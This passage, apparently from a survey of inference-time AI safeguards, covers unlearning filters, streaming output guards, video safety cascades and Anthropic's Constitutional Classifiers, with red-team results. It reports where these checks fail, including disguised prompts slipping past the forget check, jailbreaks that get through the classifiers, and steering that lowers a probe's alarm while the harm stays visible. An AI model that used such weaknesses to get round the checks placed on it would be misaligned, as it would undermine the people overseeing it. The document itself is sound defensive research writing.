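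The tester then does the following:

1. Compute the ratios for the unlearned model and for one trained without the forgotten authors.
2. For every possible value, find the share of each model's ratios that fall below it.
3. Take the largest difference between the two shares (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).
4. Report the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

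A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass. Two authors supply 40 questions, which gives 40 ratios per model. At that sample size, a largest difference of 25 percentage points gives a p-value of 0.16, 37.5 points gives 0.007, and 60 points gives 0.0000005. By this measure, Falcon3 with a perfect filter was less like a model trained without the two authors than Falcon3 with no filter. On Llama 2 7B, the filter scored higher than no safeguard (0.0002 against 0.000004), but both were far below the passing threshold.

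Blank refusals fail because a model that lacks a fact still assigns some answers higher probabilities than others, and its ratios vary from question to question. Taken literally, a reply of "I'm not sure" to every question gives every specific answer a probability of zero, so the ratio becomes zero divided by zero. Thaker and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their name search. A filter's exact score therefore depends on how the tester handles the undefined ratio, and the fact that the filter fails is more informative than the number of zeros in its score.

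The difference can matter even to users who see only outputs. If a chatbot discusses most authors freely but always responds that it is unsure about two of them, a user may guess that the provider removed those two. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) points out that such template refusals can reveal whose data was in the training set.

GUARD, Deng and colleagues' own method, lets the model give a different answer instead of refusing:

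1. A probe reads the model's activations and decides whether the prompt concerns forgotten data.
2. If so, the system finds the most similar stored answer and extracts its key phrases.
3. While the model writes, the system keeps seven candidate texts and drops any that contains a forbidden phrase or ends in a word of similar meaning.

On Llama 2 7B, this raised forget quality to 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the best fine-tuning method tested. But a pass is weak evidence with only 40 questions, since even a 30-point difference passes. Larger sets make the test stricter. When Deng and colleagues raised the number of forgotten authors to 20, GUARD's score on Llama 2 fell to 0.0000006.

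GUARD requires the provider to keep the answers it was supposed to delete, because the system looks them up. Its replacement answers may also be false. When asked about the father's profession, the guarded model wrote that he was unemployed. The test doesn't penalise this, because a model trained without the data might also invent something, but a real person who had asked for deletion might well prefer "I'm not sure."

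### Shifting probabilities without changing the main model

Logit-offset methods change the scores (logits) of the candidate tokens. Tiwary and colleagues describe them as combining the original model with auxiliary models while it writes. In one such method, δ-unlearning, the helpers are two copies of a smaller model, one of them fine-tuned to forget. The sampler adds the difference between the two copies to the large model's scores:

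$$u'=u_{\text{large}}+(u_{\text{small, unlearned}}-u_{\text{small, original}})$$

Suppose the large model gives "engineer" a score of 5 and "teacher" a score of 3, so "engineer" has a probability of 88%. The small model gives them 4 and 2, and its unlearned copy gives them 1 and 2. Adding the offsets, −3 and 0, to the large model's scores gives 2 and 3, which lowers the probability of "engineer" to 27%. This resembles Smirnov's guidance between two instructions, except that the contrast comes from fine-tuning a small model. The large model's weights don't change, but every token also requires running both the small model and its unlearned copy.

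GUARD-IT, a separate method despite its name, applies steering vectors to the model's activations, but only for relevant prompts. Turani, Parraga and colleagues introduced it in May 2026 in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*.

To prepare, they sort the documents to forget into groups by topic and average the model's activations within each group. When a prompt arrives, a small sentence encoder compares it with the groups. If no cosine similarity reaches 0.55, the model runs unchanged. Otherwise, the method averages the vectors of the matching groups and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average for retained data. It rescales the result to a typical activation's length, which gives a vector $\hat v$, and changes the activations $h$ as follows:

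$$h'=(h-\alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat v\rVert}$$

The fraction restores the original length, so the method rotates the activations without stretching them. For example, let $h=(3,4)$, $\hat v=(5,0)$ and $\alpha=0.2$. Subtracting $(1,0)$ gives $(2,4)$, which has length 4.47. Scaling it back to length 5 gives about $(2.24,4.47)$. Turani and colleagues keep the length fixed because changing it can disrupt later layers.

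They also tested whether refusal works as well as the rotation once the system has identified the relevant prompts. They kept the same prompt check but replaced the rotation with an instruction to refuse. In the table, a higher forgetting score means the model assigns less probability to the forgotten answers.

| Small Llama model | Refusal instruction | GUARD-IT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 authors: forgetting score | 0.13 | 0.68 |
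| 2 authors: overlap with forgotten answers | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 authors: forget quality | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| 10 authors: forgetting score | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 10 authors: overlap with forgotten answers | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 10 authors: forget quality | 0.00000000000006 | 0.0014 |

Turani and colleagues conclude that an instruction leaves the probabilities of the old answers in place, while the rotation changes the computation that produces them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to refusal, because an overlap of 0.80 means that the model usually ignored the instruction and gave the answer, which a hard-coded refusal would have prevented. But a hard-coded refusal would still fail the forget-quality test, as Deng and colleagues' perfect filter did.

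GUARD-IT passed that test when there were two authors to forget but failed it when there were ten. With ten, a fine-tuning method called UNDIAL balanced forgetting and utility better on the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, though with two it hardly forgot anything on the 3-billion-parameter model. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, GUARD-IT reduced the accuracy of another model, Zephyr-7B, from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, and lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. RMU reduced accuracy to 28.2%, with a slightly larger drop in MMLU. The weak results of Thaker and colleagues' filter on WMDP therefore don't show a limit of inference-time methods in general.

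The prompt check is the weak point. It recognised 86% of questions about authors the model was supposed to forget, so the other 14% went to the unmodified model. When the questions' framing was disguised, it recognised 74%. It flagged only 1% of unrelated prompts.

The rotation also leaves traces. Before unlearning, attacks that try to tell whether a text was in the training data succeeded almost perfectly, with a score of 1.0 where 0.5 is chance. After unlearning, four of the five attacks fell to about 0.25. A score below chance still carries information, because an attacker who reverses the rule gets about 0.75.

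A provider can add or withdraw a deletion by updating the stored vectors, which takes one to eleven minutes on a single GPU. Turani and colleagues recommend the method only for models that stay on the provider's servers. The stored vectors come from the data to be forgotten, so the provider has to protect them too.

### Rejecting drafts against a safe model

A filter can come with a mathematical guarantee if the provider has a second model to compare with. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed such a method, CP-k, in 2023 to keep models from copying protected works. The model drafts a text $y$, and the system compares the draft's probability under the model, $p(y)$, with its probability under a safe model, $s(y)$, which has never seen the protected work. It rejects the draft and tries again if

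$$\log\frac{p(y)}{s(y)}>k$$

Suppose the model writes a certain passage with probability 0.02, and the safe model writes it with probability 0.000001. The ratio is 20,000, and its natural logarithm is about 9.9. This is above the threshold of $k=5$, so the system rejects the passage. A ratio that large suggests the model memorised the passage, since a model without access to it would almost never produce it by chance.

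The guarantee follows from the rule. Every accepted text satisfies $p(y)\le e^k s(y)$. If a share $\nu$ of all drafts passes, discarding the rest divides each accepted text's probability by $\nu$, so its final probability $p_k(y)$ has an upper limit:

$$p_k(y)=\frac{p(y)}{\nu}\le\frac{e^k}{\nu}\,s(y)$$

With $k=5$, $e^k$ is about 148. If half the drafts pass, a text that the safe model would generate once in a million tries can appear at most 297 times in a million. The system needs two drafts on average, plus a run of the safe model to score each one. The guarantee protects a novel only if the safe model is unlikely to reproduce it. If the safe model's training data included a copy of the novel, both models would assign the passage a high probability and the system would let it through.

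Tiwary and colleagues built on this idea in November 2026 to let a provider show that it had acted on a deletion request, which they call auditability. For each answer, they compute the gap between its average per-token log-probability under the original model and under an unlearned copy. The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten item has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

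Some unlearning methods leave too small a gap to detect. For those, GapWiden trains the unlearned copy further until the average gap on forgotten data reaches 6, while holding the gap on retained data near zero. This is a weight-modifying step. GapVeil then works at inference time:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system computes the gap between the two models on that draft.
3. If the gap is below a threshold, the user gets the draft.
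4. Otherwise, the system bans the content words of the rejected draft, except those from the prompt, and asks for another.

In the example of the author's father, the second draft could no longer contain "civil" or "engineer". Without these bans, the original model would keep generating the same answer. But the bans also change the distribution the drafts are sampled from, so CP-k's bound doesn't apply.

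The table shows average results for eleven unlearning methods, before and after Tiwary and colleagues' additions. Higher scores are better throughout. The MUSE benchmark uses real news articles and books.

| Test | Forgetting | Retained knowledge | Resistance to leakage | Audit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors | 0.904 → 0.927 | 0.631 → 0.955 | 0.753 → 0.993 | 0.944 → 0.997 |
| MUSE, news | 0.575 → 0.887 | 0.569 → 0.380 | 0.769 → 0.833 | 0.846 → 0.993 |
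| MUSE, books | 0.760 → 0.917 | 0.420 → 0.400 | 0.843 → 0.902 | 0.812 → 0.994 |

Retained knowledge improved greatly on TOFU because the original model writes the answers, which avoids the damage that unlearning did to the copy. It fell by a third on the news articles, where the data to forget and the data to keep are about equal in size and share many names and phrases, so the system often rejected correct answers to harmless questions.

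The audit is weaker evidence than its near-perfect scores suggest. GapWiden trains the copy on the same quantity that the audit measures, and only the provider holds both models, so outsiders cannot check the result. The audit shows that the copy has changed, but the model that writes the answers still contains the data. Tiwary and colleagues also warn against using the method on released models, since anyone who could compare the weights might recover the data that people had asked to delete.

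### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling such methods unlearning. They would reserve the term for methods guaranteed to produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without a precisely specified part to be forgotten. They classify filters, decoding rules such as GUARD's and logit offsets as control of the deployed system, and refusal training as a form of alignment.

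They argue in part that many requests to forget don't define any $F$. "Forget Stephen King" could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Someone has to decide which of these it covers, and that decision is a policy about what the model may say.

They also argue that training data can leave a model with skills as well as facts. Suppose a company trains a model on another developer's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and then has to make the model unlearn them. A filter could stop the model from reproducing the solutions, but the model might still be better at mathematics because it trained on them. True unlearning would have to remove that extra skill too, since a model trained without the solutions would lack it.

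The case for using "unlearning" more broadly is mostly practical. Thaker and colleagues concede that their filters meet no formal definition of unlearning, but most benchmarks examine only outputs, which are all an API user receives. Few developers can afford to retrain a frontier model just for comparison. A retrained model also may not be what anyone wants, since it might still reveal a fact it learned from another source or invent a false one. Yoon and colleagues accept these points but reply that they describe a different goal, which deserves its own name and tests. They would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each came with matching evidence.

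A strict definition of unlearning would also exclude most weight-modifying methods. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing an answer, weakening the model's internal representation of it, and true forgetting, which means equivalence to retraining. None of the three families of weight-modifying methods it focuses on achieves true forgetting. Similarly, in image models, fine-tuning on unrelated pictures could bring an erased concept back. The distinction between filters and fine-tuning is therefore less clear than the dispute suggests.

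Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose. Shankar and colleagues consider it enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, but they think hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, because a determined adversary may have the weights. The wording matters most when a provider makes a promise. A person who hears that a company has "unlearned" her medical records will reasonably assume they are gone, but a filter doesn't remove them from the model.

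### Removing data before release: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that plans to publish its weights can't rely on a filter, but it can leave material out of the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and planned to publish the weights.

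Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the failure rate, but the model still passes about four times out of five. Users can't switch this safeguard off, though someone with enough skill and computing power could fine-tune the model on the missing material.

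The previous model, Kimi K3, scored only 33% on the same test. Even with the material removed, K3.1 Pro kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3 that it would otherwise have shown. Much of its hacking ability must therefore come from other training, probably including general programming practice, which a developer can't remove without making the model worse at its main job. Maier (2026) adds in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed the material only from that later stage, the model would also keep whatever the base had learned about hacking.

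## Guards that stop a response or video while it is being generated

A company that hosts its own model can check every output, but chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. If the output classifier needs the finished answer, the company can either hold the text back until the check is done, which makes every user wait, or show it immediately and let some users read harmful text before the check finishes. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99 milliseconds per token for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so users would wait about 50 seconds for the model to finish a 500-token answer.

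A streaming guard scores the answer repeatedly as it grows and can stop it partway. The difficulty is that it has to judge incomplete text. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". It might continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. Besides the usual false positives and misses, streaming therefore adds two errors:

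- **Stopping too early:** the guard stops an answer whose beginning looked suspicious but which would have stayed harmless.
- **Stopping too late:** the guard catches the harm only after the user has seen it.

A more sensitive guard makes fewer late stops but more early ones.

Checking only the prompt would avoid the timing problem, but it ignores how the model responds. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 answers from seven open models. About half the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. The gap is partly due to how "malicious" was defined, since about five in six of the malicious prompts tried to override a model's instructions rather than request harmful content. They also found that classifiers trained on whole answers reached 85% to 95% of their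 full-answer score after reading 30% of the text. They did not test a complete system that stops answers, so it is unclear how many harmless answers such a system would interrupt.

### Finding the first harmful token

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard that adds small classification layers to a Qwen3 language model. It labels the answer safe, controversial or unsafe after every token. One odd token could cause a false alarm, so the guard flags an answer only after two consecutive labels of unsafe or controversial.

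To train it, Zhao and colleagues needed to know where each harmful answer turns harmful. They cut the answer off after each token and did the following:

1. Have several language models complete the text, and check whether at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial.
2. Ask another model whether the text so far is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next.
3. Take the first token that meets both conditions as the start of the harm, and label it and every later token harmful.

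The second step is necessary because a model may tend to continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.

The guard processes each token only once. A guard built for finished answers would have to reprocess the answer from the beginning at every check, so checking a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens would mean processing 16,896 tokens in total.

This efficiency costs some accuracy. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers flagged):

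$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

On six English test sets, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version averages an F1 score of 80.4, compared with 83.6 for the version that reads finished answers. F1 doesn't measure timing, so Zhao and colleagues also had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. The guard's first flag fell within that sentence 86% of the time. Answers that included the model's reasoning were harder, and the guard caught about two-thirds of them within 128 tokens.

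### Predicting where an answer is heading

StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' guard from April 2026, estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. For a prompt $x$ and a partial answer $y_{\le t}$, the training target is the average score of $M$ possible continuations $\tilde y^{(m)}$:

$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}O\big(x,\;y_{\le t}+\tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $O$ is a safety score from 0 to 1, which the team took from the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard. They sampled 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If 12 scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75. This method resembles the first step of Zhao and colleagues' labelling but omits the second, so StreamGuard can learn to flag a response before anything harmful appears.

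Kavumba and colleagues compared the two guards on the same 813 harmful answers. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. The fourth column gives false positives on XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking answers.

| Guard, 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless answers flagged | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% | 80.4 |
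| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| StreamGuard, trained on the worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. As the last row shows, training on the most harmful of the 16 continuations, instead of the average, gave more timely stops but also 50% more false positives.

A guard could get a perfect score on the timing test by stopping every answer at the second token, because the set contains no harmless answers. In 91% of the answers, the first harmful sentence was the opening one.

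### Judging the prompt instead of the answer

Lenin and colleagues found that a guard can do well on conventional data while making little use of the answer. In their first training set, nearly 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token. Training on such data does little to teach a guard how an answer changes partway through, and the guard can rely on the prompt instead.

To test for this, they built 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway and the other stays safe. The guard has to stop the harmful answer and let the safe one finish. Their initial guard did this for only 13.9% of pairs. It stopped both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never stopped only the safe answer, which a guard that read the answers but made mistakes would probably have done for some pairs.

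On the harmful answers, the guard typically fired 40 tokens before the harm began. Its results on the safe answers are also needed to judge whether it forecast the harm well.

HaloGuard 2.0's developers released the 0.8-billion-parameter guard in November 2026. To correct the initial guard, they fine-tuned a copy on 106,043 new answers, pairing every safe answer with a harmful answer to the same prompt. About half of the harmful answers began with safe text. The pairing mattered, since an earlier attempt that relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding harmful counterparts halved the false-positive rate but cut recall by 17 points.

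The released guard averages the weights of its initial and corrected versions, leaving the monitored model's weights unchanged. It stops a response if one token has a harm probability of at least 0.975 or if two consecutive tokens each reach 0.70. It can therefore stop a one-token answer, which Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule cannot.

The correction raised HaloGuard's average F1 on the six test sets from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives from 1,465 to 912. The best Qwen3Guard-Stream model, which has 4 billion parameters, scores 81.0. One reason to doubt HaloGuard's lead is that Lenin and colleagues designed the corrective data partly around their guard's errors on these same test sets, although they excluded the test answers themselves. Another is that the lead comes entirely from two sets, HarmBench and SafeRLHF. On the other four, HaloGuard averages 81.0 and the Qwen guard 83.5. HaloGuard also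 missed 30% of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest.

Averaging the weights also made the guard worse at catching harm partway through an answer. In an earlier round of development, the corrected version alone caught 72.6% of such cases, while the average caught 47.6%. The average still had the higher F1 (81.0 against 76.3), so a provider that chose a guard by F1 would pick the one that missed more of these cases.

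### Buffers and speed

Even a good guard lets through the tokens generated between the start of harmful content and its detection. Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of text for the most severe risks. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back one sentence at a time, checking each while the model writes the next, so the user sees only sentences that have passed.

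Yu and colleagues also compared several guards on WildGuardTest. On average, SentGuard first fired in sentence 2.6 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B in sentence 13.2, with similar false-positive rates of 4.5% and 4.0%. On their own test set, the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 45.4% of safe answers when judging them sentence by sentence. The streaming version wrongly flagged 12.6%, so training on partial text reduces early stops.

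For narrow policies that can be written as exact rules, *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) presents a streaming filter that behaves exactly like a check on the complete text, though it cannot recognise paraphrases.

A buffer also makes it possible to repair an answer. Zhao and colleagues combined their guard with CARE, a system that discards the flagged text and has the model try again. With a 40-token buffer and up to five retries, a small Qwen model's share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Users waited an average of 70 extra tokens.

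Speed matters because a slow guard lets more text through. If the guard takes $r$ milliseconds per decision and the model takes $g$ per token, Kavumba and colleagues estimate the extra tokens shown as

$$L=\max\left(0,\;\lceil r/g\rceil-1\right)$$

If a guard takes 25 milliseconds per decision and the model takes 10 milliseconds per token, the ratio is 2.5, which rounds up to 3, so two extra tokens get out. StreamGuard took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on its size. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so even the largest version of StreamGuard kept up, by 0.3 milliseconds.

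HaloGuard's published figure is much lower, at 0.37 milliseconds per token, but it measures average computing time rather than delay. The guard processes one token from each of 64 answers together in 23.7 milliseconds, and dividing by 64 gives 0.37. Checking each user's token still takes the full 23.7 milliseconds, which is fast enough for the 70-billion-parameter model but not for the 8-billion-parameter one. Lenin and colleagues expect software optimisation to reduce the delay for single answers.

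### Exposure in streamed video

Some video generators also stream their output, showing each short chunk as soon as it is ready. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, measure a guard by its exposure, the number of harmful frames the viewer has already seen when it acts. If harm begins in chunk $\nu$, the guard stops the video at chunk $\tau$, and chunk $t$ contains $h_t$ harmful frames, then

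$$E=\sum_{t=\nu}^{\tau-1}h_t$$

The generator in their main tests makes 81-frame videos that play at 16 frames a second. It makes each video in seven chunks, with nine frames in the first and 12 in each of the others. Suppose eight frames in chunk 3 are harmful, as is every frame in the later chunks. A guard that withholds chunk 5 and stops the video has already let through 8 + 12 = 20 harmful frames, or 1.25 seconds. If it withholds chunk 3 instead, no harmful frames get through. A check on the finished clip runs only after all 56 harmful frames have been generated.

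Checking every chunk with a video-language model is accurate but takes a lot of compute. Cao and colleagues therefore use a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier (a probe on the generator's activations) screens every chunk and the video-language model checks only the chunks the probe flags. A false alarm from the probe leads to one extra check and doesn't stop the video, so the probe can be very sensitive.

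They tested this on 374 videos from harmful requests and 225 from harmless ones. The first results column shows the average for the harmful requests, and the other two cover the harmless ones.

| Safeguard | Harmful frames shown | Harmless videos stopped | Frames checked per harmless video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0% | 0 |
| Image classifier on every frame | 9.36 | 1.3% | 80.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 1.8% | 80.1 |
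| Probe alone | 6.61 | 4.4% | 0 |
| Video model on randomly chosen chunks | 37.20 | 0.9% | 4.8 |
| Probe, then video model | 2.35 | 0.4% | 5.3 |

The cascade checks about a fifteenth as many harmless frames as running the video model on every chunk does, but it lets through 1.4 more harmful frames. The random row shows that most of the benefit comes from choosing the right chunks. The image classifier does worse partly because it classifies each frame separately, and some harm depends on the order of frames, such as a child's hand moving towards a hot stove.

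The automatic labels for harmful frames favour the video model, because the system that produced them included that model. But the ranking was the same when people judged 70 complete videos. They found 48.6 harmful frames with the unprotected generator, 3.1 with the cascade and 1.2 with the video model run on every chunk.

A simple prompt filter did even better in the main test. It blocked 366 of the 374 harmful requests and no harmless ones, and the eight it missed produced nothing harmful. These requests were easy to filter because they named the harm openly. When Cao and colleagues used reworded requests that the filter accepted, the generator produced 14.9 harmful frames without protection and 2.6 with the cascade. The generator can also produce harmful content that nobody requested. Cao and colleagues used automatic labeling, which flagged such content in 24% of videos from ordinary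 requests in risky settings, such as an amateur boxing match.

### Why a new prompt may not remove the harm

It might seem better to switch to a safe prompt and let the video continue. But the generator makes each chunk from three things: fresh noise $\epsilon_t$, the prompt $c$ and a stored state $S_{t-1}$ that records earlier chunks and keeps the scene consistent:

$$(z_t,S_t)=G(\epsilon_t,c,S_{t-1})$$

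Here $z_t$ is the new chunk. A new prompt changes only $c$, so if a fight has already started, the stored state still contains it and makes the next chunk more likely to continue it.

Cao and colleagues tried to repair videos by withholding the flagged chunk, returning to the previous state and generating the chunk again. Adding a steering vector reduced exposure only from 46.25 to 40.74 frames, and switching to a safe prompt reduced it to 36.51. Combining both methods and also rewriting the stored record of the last two chunks reduced it to 36.03. The small gain from rewriting suggests that the stored state may not be the only obstacle, although older chunks could still have carried the harm.

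Steering also lowered the probe's score below the alarm threshold in 88% of cases, though most of the harm remained visible. The steering vector came from the same activations that the probe uses, so it changed the probe's input more than it changed the picture.

The stored state also delays detection when a user changes a harmless video into a harmful one. This was tested on 360 videos whose prompt changed partway through, including 120 that switched to another harmless prompt as a control. The cascade reduced exposure only from 10.9 frames to 6.6. The picture turned harmful before the activations clearly showed it. Using the video model to check the picture itself in every chunk reduced exposure to 1.5 frames.

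## Constitutional Classifiers: screening whole exchanges at low cost

Anthropic guards its Claude language models with Constitutional Classifiers, which read both what users ask and what the model answers. The first version, published in January 2025, blocked most attacks but added nearly a quarter to the cost of running the model. The second, published in January 2026, uses a cascade, like the one for streamed video, and adds about 1%.

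Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed the first version of the classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on almost every question in a field. A person without scientific training who wanted to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would not help them much.

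### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language that lists what is forbidden and what is allowed. The rules for chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, but allow explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into training data as follows:

1. Have a language model without refusal training write requests in every category, then write harmful and harmless answers to them.
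2. Remove any refusals that the model produced by accident.
3. Translate and rephrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Have a model invent new attacks and add those.
5. Add a large pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers to keep false positives down.

The allowed topics matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry may learn to block chemistry in general. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weights guard built on the same principle and also lists legitimate contexts to preserve, such as journalism and victim support.

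When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new data and train new classifiers without changing the main model. Sharma and colleagues argue that filtering the main model's training data is less flexible, and that unlearning often leaves some of the unwanted knowledge behind. They also tried fine-tuning models to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but the refusals did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code. Classifiers can be combined with any of these methods, and the Claude models they guard also have refusal training.

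### One classifier for the prompt and one for the answer

Both classifiers in the first version are fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the prompt, while the output classifier reads only the answer and gives a score after every token. If a score passes a threshold, the system stops generating the answer.

Let $y$ be 1 if an answer is harmful as a whole and 0 if it is harmless, and let $p_i$ be the output classifier's score after $i$ of the answer's $T$ tokens. Training minimises

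$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{next}}+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_i)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Sharma and colleagues add the usual next-token prediction loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{next}}$, with weight $\lambda$ to stabilise training. Every token gets the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict that label before the answer is complete, as Yang and Klein's classifier for steering text does.

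Once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score later cannot restart it, so only the highest score so far (the running maximum) matters. For scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the running maximum is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. Training on the running maximum worked better but could be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token influences the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with the individual scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

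### What the first version blocked and cost

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype, offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could break it. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They had to find a single attack that drew answers to ten forbidden CBRN questions. Another language model graded the answers for relevant detail, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

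None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When the graders required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their attacks. Sharma and colleagues use this result to roughly estimate the protection. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This assumes the steps are independent. The real chance would be higher, because an attack that works on one question probably works on similar ones, and an attacker can try again.

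The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, which made it impractical as a product. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of allowed topics, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it only with rules about chemical weapons. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

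To check whether the output classifier stopped answers too late, Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked answer at the token where the classifier would have stopped it, and had a language model judge the text the user would already have seen. That text was harmful in 117 of 10,000 attempts.

On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the increase was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable for chemistry questions. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, so the small increase partly reflects the narrow subject the classifiers covered.

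The 23.7% increase in compute is estimated from Anthropic's per-token prices. The average request in the sample had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, so most of the cost came from input. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and the classifiers process almost only input, so the percentage increase would be smaller for short prompts with long answers. The estimate assumes that the output classifier processes the finished answer once and that the classifiers run on well-optimised software.

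In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, feedback that a real attacker would lack. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a real service it could have responded to the first successful attacks.

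### Reading the answer together with the prompt

The first version's main weakness was that it judged the prompt and the answer separately. In further testing, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that harm can be clear from the two together but not from either alone. An attacker who disguises a request gets worse answers, because the disguise makes the model's task harder. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 49% and 32% under two forms of disguise. The gap between those two scores suggests that other disguises could reduce accuracy even less.

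Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then reads the answer alongside the prompt, in batches of tokens, as the model writes. Like Qwen3Guard-Stream, it reuses its earlier computation instead of rereading the conversation. The existing input classifier worked well when given both the prompt and the answer, so no special training was necessary.

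To compare the systems, Cunningham and colleagues paid red-teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) to seek answers to eight forbidden CBRN questions. They counted a serious failure whenever one attack got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Red-teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries against the first version, which had been rebuilt for the comparison. They found two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and those four took an average of 27 hours to find. The only attack to do so against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

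With so few failures, the improvement is uncertain. At the first version's failure rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four failures on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the first version's pair of classifiers, which had checked answers with a smaller model.

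### A cheaper classifier in front

A cascade of classifiers reduces the compute needed to screen exchanges. The first classifier is about a third of the size of the second and sends it about 10% of exchanges.

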